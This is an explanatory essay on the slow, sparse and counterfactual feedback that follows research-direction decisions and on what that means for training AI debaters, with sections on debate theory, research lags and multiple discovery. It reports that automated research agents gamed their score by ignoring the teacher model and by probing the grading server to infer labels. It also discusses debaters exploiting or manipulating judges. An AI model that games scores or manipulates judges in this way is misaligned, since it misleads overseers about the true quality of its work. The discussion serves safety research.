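# Delayed, sparse and counterfactual feedback on research-direction decisions, and what it means for training AI debaters

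## What is a research-direction decision, and how would AI debaters be trained to argue one?

A research-direction decision is a choice to put people, money or time into one line of research rather than another. A funding agency makes one when it backs a programme over its rival, and a doctoral student makes one when choosing a thesis topic. These decisions are hard to grade because the results come years later and nobody sees what the rejected direction would have produced. AI debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue opposing sides of a question and a judge, usually weaker than they are, decides who wins. Some AI safety researchers hope that systems trained this way could help people choose research directions. But training requires a score for the system to improve, and it is not obvious where a trustworthy score for this kind of decision would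 come from.

Most research work is easier to grade than a research-direction decision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own work the AI company has handed to its model Claude, sorts tasks by seniority. A junior employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one works out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Only the last of these is a research-direction decision. By Anthropic's account, Claude already matches or beats skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing goals. This gap matters more as the delegated share of research grows. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of that share.

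Researchers often call the missing skill "research taste". *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the choice of what to read, which problems to work on and which methods to use. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also includes the choice of problems in its definition, but measures only how well a model designs and interprets experiments on a problem it is given. The best model beat the human experts on that test and needed less than half the experimental compute to reach their scores. That result is no evidence about how well the model chooses directions, and being good at experiments doesn't seem to guarantee being good at choosing directions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

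### A research problem with a score

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, is a good example of research that a score can grade within hours. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored every method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

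PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran the experiments and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each training run took less than two hours. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

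They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and inferred the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they could catch them because the correct answers existed and the team could test any method again on fresh data.

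The PGR graded methods, but not the decision to work on weak-to-strong supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and the company counts scoping a research project among the "fuzzier" tasks that are much harder to check. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. They also gave each of the nine agents a different, vague starting direction, because without one the agents crowded onto a few ideas and made less progress. A high score also didn't establish that a method would be useful elsewhere. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their quick trial is more to blame than the method. They may be right, but the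 score of 0.97 isn't enough to determine that. In a follow-up, Anthropic set Claude to work on ten alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy, again with benchmarks to grade each attempt, and still called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Wen and colleagues suggest that taste may matter less than people think. If good taste just means picking directions that turn out well, a laboratory could perhaps try many directions instead. This is quite plausible when an hour of an agent's work costs $22, but much less so when a single try takes a team several years. Cheaper agents will let laboratories replace judgment with many attempts in more cases, though faster research does not by itself shorten the wait to find out whether anyone else can use the result.

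Small direction choices inside a working day fall somewhere in between. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of these comparisons, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic points out that it picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so the figures do not rank models against people. The comparison is also weak because nobody carried out the steps the models proposed, so the judge was comparing a known detour with a guess about something that never happened.

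### Twenty researcher-years

Suppose a laboratory has 20 researcher-years, say ten people for two years. It must choose between research directions A and B, and either one needs the whole team. One AI system argues for A, another argues for B, and a judge decides.

Statisticians have a convenient notation for this. Write Y(A) for the result if the laboratory chooses A, and Y(B) for the result if it chooses B, both on the same scale and at the same date. (Someone has to fix the scale and the date, and people can disagree about both.) These are the potential outcomes. The value of choosing A over B is the difference

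Y(A) − Y(B)

and the laboratory will only ever observe one of the two terms. If it picks A and ends up with a result worth 7, the choice was worth 7 − Y(B), and Y(B) is a counterfactual: what would have happened under the other choice. Y(B) also includes whatever other laboratories would have done about A in the meantime, so it cannot simply be set to zero.

The automated weak-to-strong researcher hardly had this problem. An agent could test whether method A beat method B by trying both on the same day and comparing their PGRs. In two years, or about 17,500 hours, a single agent could finish more than 8,000 two-hour runs one after another. In the same time, the laboratory completes direction A once and never completes direction B.

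The result also has to be kept apart from decision quality, meaning how good the choice was given what people could know when they made it. Write I for the information available at the time. The quality of choosing A is then the expected difference,

E[ Y(A) − Y(B) | I ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways things might have gone, weighted by their probability. Say that A has a one-in-five chance of a result worth 50 and otherwise yields nothing, while B reliably yields 6. On average A is worth 10, so choosing A is better by 4. Four times out of five, however, the laboratory that makes the better choice ends up with nothing, and a laboratory that chose B has 6 to show for it. Anyone who ranks the two decisions by their results will usually get the order wrong, an error that psychologists call outcome bias. The example does assume that the laboratory cares about the average and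 that somebody knows the one-in-five figure. In practice the probabilities are most of what the debaters would be arguing about.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a method for questions whose answers a human cannot check directly. The simplest form of the game has five steps, illustrated here with the laboratory's choice.

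1. Both debaters see the question: should the laboratory choose A or B?
2. Each debater states its answer. In the 2018 version they are free to give the same one; here one defends A and the other B.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater told it the most true and useful things.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

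Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a judge can get good answers from systems that know far more than it does. Irving and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis to test and expected the answer to vary by setting.

Debate is appealing partly because it can be short. The full case for A is a large tree of points, replies and replies to replies, but a debate follows only one path down it. Suppose the debater for A says that a recent pilot study removed the main obstacle, and the debater for B answers that the pilot used a toy problem. The debater for A must then defend the pilot on that point or lose. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so how the path ends is evidence about the whole tree. Irving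 and colleagues compared this with Go, where an amateur can learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

They backed this up with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge in the analogy is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer questions in the class P. If it checks a solution that someone else supplies, it can answer questions in NP. If it judges a debate of polynomial length between perfect players, it can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Perfect play is a strong assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety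 via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 argument let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can win using only a polynomial number of steps, and which also cover systems that behave partly at random.

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. This result depends on the fact that neither player could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues make the same point with another example, in which debating whether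 a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The main trouble with using debate for a research-direction decision is that Y(A) and Y(B) do not exist yet when the debate ends, so neither debater can reveal them. The debaters can reveal only evidence that already exists, such as the pilot study's data or the number of other groups working on A. A good debate could therefore give the judge a much better view of I, but at best its verdict would track decision quality. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. In the laboratory's case, a debater might do this by showing that the evidence cannot separate A from B. That would be honest and useful, but the laboratory would still have to decide what its ten researchers should work on.

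Research planning is among the intended uses of debate-trained systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model inside an AI company that helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. It considers tasks that would take a person five to 15 days and excludes questions that depend on value judgements. Twenty researcher-years is a much bigger commitment, and choosing between A and B involves value judgements if they serve different ends. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) doubts that anyone has a usable oversight signal for value-laden questions.

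UK AISI also worries about obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Under the ordinary rules, the dishonest debater then wins. A forecast of where a field will be in ten years, built from dozens of individually plausible steps, seems prone to this problem.

### From verdict to training signal

Playing the game once changes nothing in the debaters. To make them better at it, developers use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The model in training, known as the policy, produces an output, in this case a speech. It then receives a number, the reward or training signal. The algorithm adjusts the model so that speeches with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest version the adjustment is

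θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(speech)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, π(speech) for the probability that the model produces that speech, r for the reward, b for the average reward in similar debates and α for a small step size. The term with ∇ is the change in parameters that would make the speech more likely. The sign of r − b determines whether the algorithm moves towards that change or away from it.

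This rule doesn't account for whether a speech is true, so if false speeches earn high rewards, the model learns to give them. A speech can also win or lose for reasons that have little to do with its merits, so one reward is weak evidence and training takes a great many debates. The algorithm cannot take the step until it receives r.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both sides of a debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) In one role the model solves a mathematics problem, and in the other it argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, judges each debate eight times. The solver's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes go to the solver, the rewards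 are 0.75 and 0.25. The laboratory's debaters could be rewarded the same way, with r as the share of votes for A. Irving and colleagues had planned to use human judges, but because human time is expensive, they proposed training a second model to predict the human verdict and having it score most of the debates.

They also saw a reason to prefer a graded score to a plain win or loss. A debater that is losing has an incentive to gamble, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight, and in a debate the gamble may be a misleading claim. A graded score discourages gambles that lower the debater's average score.

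Kenton and colleagues could check the judge because mathematics problems have known answers. They kept those answers out of debate training to imitate tasks that have none, such as open-ended research. On such tasks, a debater may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without anyone noticing, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists the exploitation of judges as an open challenge for debate training. Some worry that training debaters to win means training them to manipulate, and Michael answers that we have to rely on the other debater to expose the manipulation. This repeats the 2018 claim, but in a debate over research directions the opponent has no known answer to cite.

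The update rule works the same way whatever supplies r, so the laboratory could in principle drop the verdict and reward its debaters by what the research eventually produced. It would then wait years for each reward, while the models it meant to train went out of date. It would also collect few rewards, because laboratories make few decisions of this size and many of them never reach a clear outcome. The results would be confounded, because causes such as luck, funding and the encouragement of being the chosen direction would affect them along with the merits of the choice. Each reward would also need a value for Y(B), the result of research that nobody did.

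## How long does it take to learn whether a research direction paid off?

The figure most often given for medicine is 17 years. Three separate studies arrived at it as the time research takes to reach clinical practice, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, point out that the three studies timed different, though overlapping, parts of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. The figures they collected depend heavily on where the clock starts and stops:

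| Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of an AIDS trial | Publication of the trial | 5.5 | 3.9–7 (middle half) |
| Publication of a study | British clinical guideline | 8 | 0–49 |
| First description of a treatment | Highly cited paper on it | 24 | 14–44 (middle half) |
| Research that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | 28 | 11–67 |

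Several of the studies in the review started with a success and traced it back, so they leave out the directions that failed. Failures may also take longer to be published. Morris and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which positive results took four to five years to be published, while negative or null results took six to eight. A developer who collected these outcomes as training data after five and a half years would find the positive results but not the negative or null ones.

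The assumed lag affects how worthwhile past research looks. One estimate put the health return on British cardiovascular research at 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return rises to 13%, and with 25 years it falls to 6%.

### Delayed recognition

Sometimes a result is published but gets little attention for years. Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2*, defined this pattern as a paper having at most 10 citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in his database fit this definition.

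Garfield also describes the case of inhibin, a hormone from the testes and ovaries that helps regulate fertility. In 1923 Mottram and Cramer reported that irradiating the testes of rats affected the pituitary gland, and in 1932 McCullagh named the supposed hormone. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, and most researchers lost interest. De Jong, a later specialist, called 1940 to 1965 the period of "denial of the existence of inhibin", and anyone grading the direction in 1950 would reasonably have called it a dead end. Direct evidence accumulated after 1965. In 1976 de Jong and Sharpe showed that a substance in ovarian fluid had the predicted effect in castrated rats, and citations to McCullagh's paper started to climb, more than 40 years after its publication. By 1990 researchers were discussing inhibin as a possible male contraceptive.

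The wait can also depend on an invention in another field. In 1951 Thomas Anderson published a way of preparing specimens for the electron microscope. Colleagues admired the pictures, but the paper did not pass 10 citations a year until its nineteenth year, when scanning electron microscopes had become practical. That date would have been very hard to predict from the merits of the method.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in 22 million papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. Instead of choosing cut-offs as Garfield had, they drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual record fell below the line:

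B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it gets 20, has a B of 90. If the 20 citations come in year 50 instead, B is 490. The highest score in the data, 11,600, is for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations rose sharply in 2002.

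Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition vary continuously, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, rose sharply only in 2002. Those to a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide did so in 2007. Among the top thousand or so sleeping beauties, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so the experts best able to judge the work when it appeared were often in the wrong field to see its use.

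For the average paper, few early citations are still a reasonable sign that few will follow. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming a sleeping beauty. But a funder hoping for a rare, enormous success cares a lot about the exceptions. Citations also measure only attention to a finding, and people may benefit from it much later or never.

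### From papers to patents

A patent that cites a paper is some evidence that somebody wants to use the finding. According to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023), papers funded by the European Research Council take 3.7 years on average to be cited in a patent application, and some take 10 or 12. The true average is probably higher, because this one leaves out papers that no patent has cited yet. The projects received their funding between 2007 and 2016, and patents had cited only 40% of them by the time of the count.

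Clean energy seems to be slower. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* found that the average lag between a scientific publication and the clean-energy patents that draw on it has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. Findings spread faster when nobody has to build anything from them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that they usually take about three years to spread between American universities. Between firms, the delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology.

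These lags are for direct use, and indirect use takes longer. Kellogg Insight describes a study that traced citations from patent to patent until they reached a research article. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% eventually connected to a patent, with payoffs in "a couple of decades". Early popularity among scientists also doesn't identify which papers inventors will want. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018), the papers most cited by other papers overlapped little with those most cited by patents.

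### Quick proofs and slow experiments

In 2026 AI systems write proofs that a computer can check line by line, so mathematicians can sometimes learn within days whether a result is true. Biologists have no equivalent, and Peter Hall (2026) explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a predicted protein function still has to be tested in a living system.

Even in mathematics, though, checking a proof doesn't show whether the problem was worth choosing. Ke and colleagues found that mathematics, physics and chemistry produce sleeping beauties, papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited, at an unusually high rate. A field can therefore verify its results reliably and still take decades to learn which ones matter.

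AI is also changing which part of research takes the most time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the previous two years, towards work such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Still, the direction of the change makes sense, because if AI helps scientists produce ideas faster but doesn't speed up experiments, more ideas will be left waiting to be tested.

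Suppose a treatment takes 17 years, with three spent on reading, analysis and writing, and 14 on experiments, trials and adoption. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total only falls to 14.3 years.

The slow part can shrink too when people try hard enough. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. But much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was decades older than the virus, so the wait was much longer if measured from the decision to fund that science.

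### Predicting the result from early measures

If the eventual outcome takes 15 years, researchers can try to predict it from what is visible after two. Economists have a formal method for this, the surrogate index, developed by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and background characteristics. The method needs an older dataset that contains both early measures and eventual outcomes, and a new experiment that so far has only the early measures.

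Write S for the early measures and Y for the eventual outcome. The older data give the average outcome for each value of S:

μ(S) = E[ Y | S ]

The analyst then replaces each unknown outcome in the new experiment with μ(S) and compares the averages. (The full method also takes account of characteristics fixed beforehand, such as the field or the size of the team.)

The laboratory with 20 researcher-years makes only one choice, so imagine a funder with 100 small projects. It randomly assigns 50 to direction A and 50 to direction B. A project passes an early test if another group builds on it within two years. In the funder's old records, projects that passed were worth 10 on average after 15 years, and those that failed were worth 2. This time, 60% of the A projects pass and 35% of the B projects do.

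Index for A = 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 2 = 6.8

Index for B = 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 2 = 4.8

The funder concludes, 13 years early, that A is better by 2 per project.

This works only if the early measure captures everything about the choice that matters for the eventual outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this "surrogacy" assumption formally: once the analyst knows S and the background characteristics, knowing whether a project belonged to A or B gives no further information about Y. Suppose B also trains people in a technique that nobody needs until year eight, and this adds 3 to the value of every B project. No group builds on the technique in the first two years, so S misses it. The true average for B is then 7.8, and B beats A by 1. The index still ranks A higher, and running more projects would only make the funder more confident in that wrong ranking.

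An unmeasured cause can create a similar problem. Well-connected teams may attract early followers and also do well in the long run, for reasons unrelated to the followers. The old records would then make early uptake look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns about this confounding and describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement with a product but lowers long-term retention.

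The index also assumes that the old relationship between S and Y still holds. This is a strong assumption for research directions, because records with 15-year outcomes describe projects that began at least 15 years ago. In a field like AI, it is doubtful that early uptake still predicts long-term outcomes in the same way.

Businesses have had some success with the method. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on the actual figures. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the modelling can improve on a simple early count. But the company could check its predictions after only 18 months, while a funder of research might have to wait until most of the people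 involved had retired.

### Is alignment research a special case?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has a worse feedback problem than most sciences. Physics recovered from a widespread error because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, and that alignment cannot rely on it at all. If researchers wrongly conclude that an advanced AI system is safe, its developer may deploy it, and the first clear evidence of the error could be a catastrophe.

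Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research on making AI more capable, where a team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark and tries again. Alignment researchers have to work with substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues also list allocating resources between research directions among the important tasks for which human judgment is systematically flawed and hard to correct.

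Part of this difficulty is common to all research. No science can train a model on long-term impact. A developer training a model on drug research can't wait for clinical trials to finish before each update, and capabilities researchers can't wait for the next large training run to test every idea. Both use quicker measures and risk optimising the wrong thing. Much of alignment research is also no harder to assess than other work, because colleagues can check whether an experiment was sound or whether a tool does what its makers intended. On this view, only the last step, from a useful technique to a safe superintelligence, is unusually hard to verify.

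The reply seems right about delay, since outcomes in any field can arrive too late to train on, but it doesn't answer the worry about safety. A failed drug trial is costly, but researchers can learn from it and start again. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the worst failures in alignment may leave nobody able to do that.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides the field by how people can evaluate the work. Empirical alignment research includes experiments on whether models cheat and on what happens inside them when they give a false explanation. Carlsmith considers this work about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and in some ways easier, because researchers can inspect and alter a model directly and run experiments at computer speed. Conceptual research includes threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can yet test. People evaluate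 it mainly by thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at that fairly weak.

Conceptual research can become empirical. Carlsmith lists the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues as conceptual research, but by 2026 Kenton and colleagues could train debaters and measure the results. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to fund debate had no such evidence. Choosing between two empirical directions can pose the same difficulty, because each may produce clean experiments within weeks without showing which one will matter for more advanced systems.

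## Would the discovery have been made anyway?

If a laboratory chooses direction A and makes a discovery, the value of that choice depends on when, if ever, someone else would have made the discovery. Another group might have made it a year later, in which case the choice brought it forward by a year, or nobody might have made it for decades. Two teams sometimes make the same finding independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. These cases provide some data on this part of Y(B), the result if the laboratory had chosen B.

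### Merton's multiples

The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. On this view, a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made the same discoveries. Brooke recounts that Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that a discovery made once is just a multiple that somebody forestalled.

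Great scientists can make a difference even if others would eventually have made the same discoveries. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as the equivalent of a considerable array of lesser scientists, because it would have taken many of them to make those discoveries.

For a long time the evidence consisted of lists of multiple discoveries. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published about 150 cases in 1922. Merton's collection had 264, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached 1,434 after a decade of manual searching. These lists prove that multiple discovery happens, but they don't show how often, because nobody also listed the discoveries made only once. Simonton's 1,434 cases would be a large share of 3,000 discoveries but a tiny share of 30 million. The lists also leave out failed attempts. Merton noted that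 historians usually don't know how many other people worked on a problem without solving it, so a discovery can be called "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has specified.

### How often two teams find the same thing

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of how often results in a whole population are discovered independently more than once. The oldest comes from a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Over careers that included many projects, 63% said yes. Only 1.2% said they had already been anticipated on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through that project, the risk per project was about 2.5%.

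Structural biology allows a better count. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein usually have to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database, before they can publish. The entry stays hidden until the paper comes out, so researchers can use the records to identify cases where two teams finished the same protein without seeing each other's data. Clancy cites a figure of 2.9% of proteins, from a 2020 version of the main study. The published version, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), reports 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of projects and every race involves at least two. Both probably understate how often another team could have made the discovery, since the main count leaves out any team that was only halfway through when its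 rival published.

The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so when two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had been first. It issued 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that by 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%, even assuming that every decision involved independent invention. I suspect much of the gap between 0.02% and 5% comes from the different criteria used to count two results as the same.

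Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team is to lose priority between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%. This weakens Merton's argument from behaviour, because scientists who worry about rivals may be overestimating how many they have.

### Twenty years without a second finder

These are rates of simultaneous discovery, but a funder wants to know whether somebody would have made the discovery eventually. That is very hard to observe, because once a finding is public, the people most able to rediscover it read about it and work on something else. Clancy therefore extrapolates, assuming a fixed chance p each year that somebody else publishes the finding. The chance that nobody does so in 20 years is then (1 − p)²⁰.

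| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody repeats the finding in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

The 2 to 3% figure comes from the studies of scientific papers and assumes that a project takes a year. If it takes two years, the chance that nobody repeats the finding rises to between 74% and 82%. So if a scientist had dropped the project behind a typical paper, the finding would probably still have been unknown two decades later.

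The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but it might rise as other researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on. A bigger problem is that it treats all ideas alike, when important ideas attract more researchers. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) measured each protein's importance by predicting its citations from what a biologist could know before starting, such as the number of earlier papers on it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Clancy adds that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

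This is why the table includes a rate of 10%. Clancy offers it as an illustration of the rate an important idea might face, not as a measurement, but the direction is convincing. When an idea looks important in advance, plenty of other researchers will pursue it if one gives up. But few people work on ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, so if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries. The sleeping beauties described earlier are plausible examples, since a paper that almost nobody built on for decades probably had few rivals when it was written.

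When every expert agrees that a research direction is promising, their agreement is evidence both that the direction matters and that other people will pursue it. Choosing a direction that experts favor can therefore have low counterfactual impact, meaning a small difference between what happened and what would have happened without the choice.

Backup also depends on funders continuing to pay for it. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it in any year. The chance that all ten fail for 20 years is 13%. If a funder decides that ten teams are wasteful because the discovery is nearly inevitable, and keeps only two, the chance that both fail is 67%. In 1963, Merton made this argument against cutting duplicate grants.

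### How many years of credit

The rediscovery rate can be turned into an estimate of how much credit a discovery deserves. Suppose it is worth b a year from the moment somebody makes it, and other people would make it at a constant rate p. At time t, the laboratory deserves credit only if nobody else would have found it by then, which has probability e^(−pt). Economists also count later benefits for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of r, a benefit at time t is multiplied by e^(−rt). Adding up all future years gives

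credit = ∫₀^∞ b e^(−rt) e^(−pt) dt = b / (r + p)

The chance of rediscovery, p, therefore acts like an addition to the discount rate, r. If r is 3%, the laboratory gets credit for 33.3 years of benefit when p is zero, 20 years when p is 2%, and 7.7 years when p is 10%.

Accounting for whether others would have made the discovery can reverse a ranking of research directions. Suppose direction A leads to a famous result worth 2 a year, which others would find at a rate of 10% a year. Direction B leads to an obscure result worth 1 a year, which others would find at a rate of 2% a year. The credit is 15.4 for A and 20 for B, so the laboratory adds more by choosing B, even though A's result is worth twice as much a year. At these rates, A's result would have to be worth 2.6 times as much as B's for the credits to be equal.

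A delay before the benefits start doesn't change this comparison, as long as a rival's version would face the same delay. If both results take 17 years to reach anyone, the credit for each shrinks by about 40%.

The formula leaves out some potentially important effects. If the laboratory makes the discovery first, its rivals are free to work on something else, which is also a benefit. Racing can also make the work worse. Hill and Stein found that researchers finished work on the most promising proteins over two months faster than on the least promising, with quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The largest difficulty is that nobody knows p for a particular direction. If r is 3%, raising p from 1% to 3% cuts the credit from 25 years to 16.7, and two debaters could argue indefinitely about which value of p is right.

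### Looking for inevitability in citations

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to settle Merton's claim with data on more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high D suggests that researchers now cite the new paper in place of the older work. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with a high D and looked for ones that shared a most-cited reference. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. For example, two 1953 papers, one by Watson and Crick and one by Franklin and Gosling, displaced Pauling and Corey's mistaken triple-helix model of DNA. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs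 are rare but inevitable under the right conditions.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. Two papers can overtake the same older paper without making the same discovery, and one team may have learned from the other. DNA is a poor example of independent discovery, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished X-ray data. Li and colleagues themselves write, in a chart heading, that multiple discoveries "are not independent". Their sample also contains only breakthroughs that happened, so it can't show how many possible breakthroughs nobody made.

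The number of finders per discovery is more informative. If many researchers each had the same small chance of making any given discovery, that number would follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k finders) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

If the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution with a mean μ of one, 37% of possible discoveries would have no finder, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. So even this simple model, which researchers associate with Merton, leaves many discoveries unmade. Li and colleagues found that the observed numbers of finders have a much longer tail than a Poisson distribution. They still interpret this as support for inevitability, but it fits at least as well with the protein data, where a few problems attract many researchers and most attract very few.

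*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can also fail on simultaneous discoveries, the cases of interest here. In 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and their papers cited each other. Later papers cited both, which is scored as a sign that neither had displaced earlier work. This lowered one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64.

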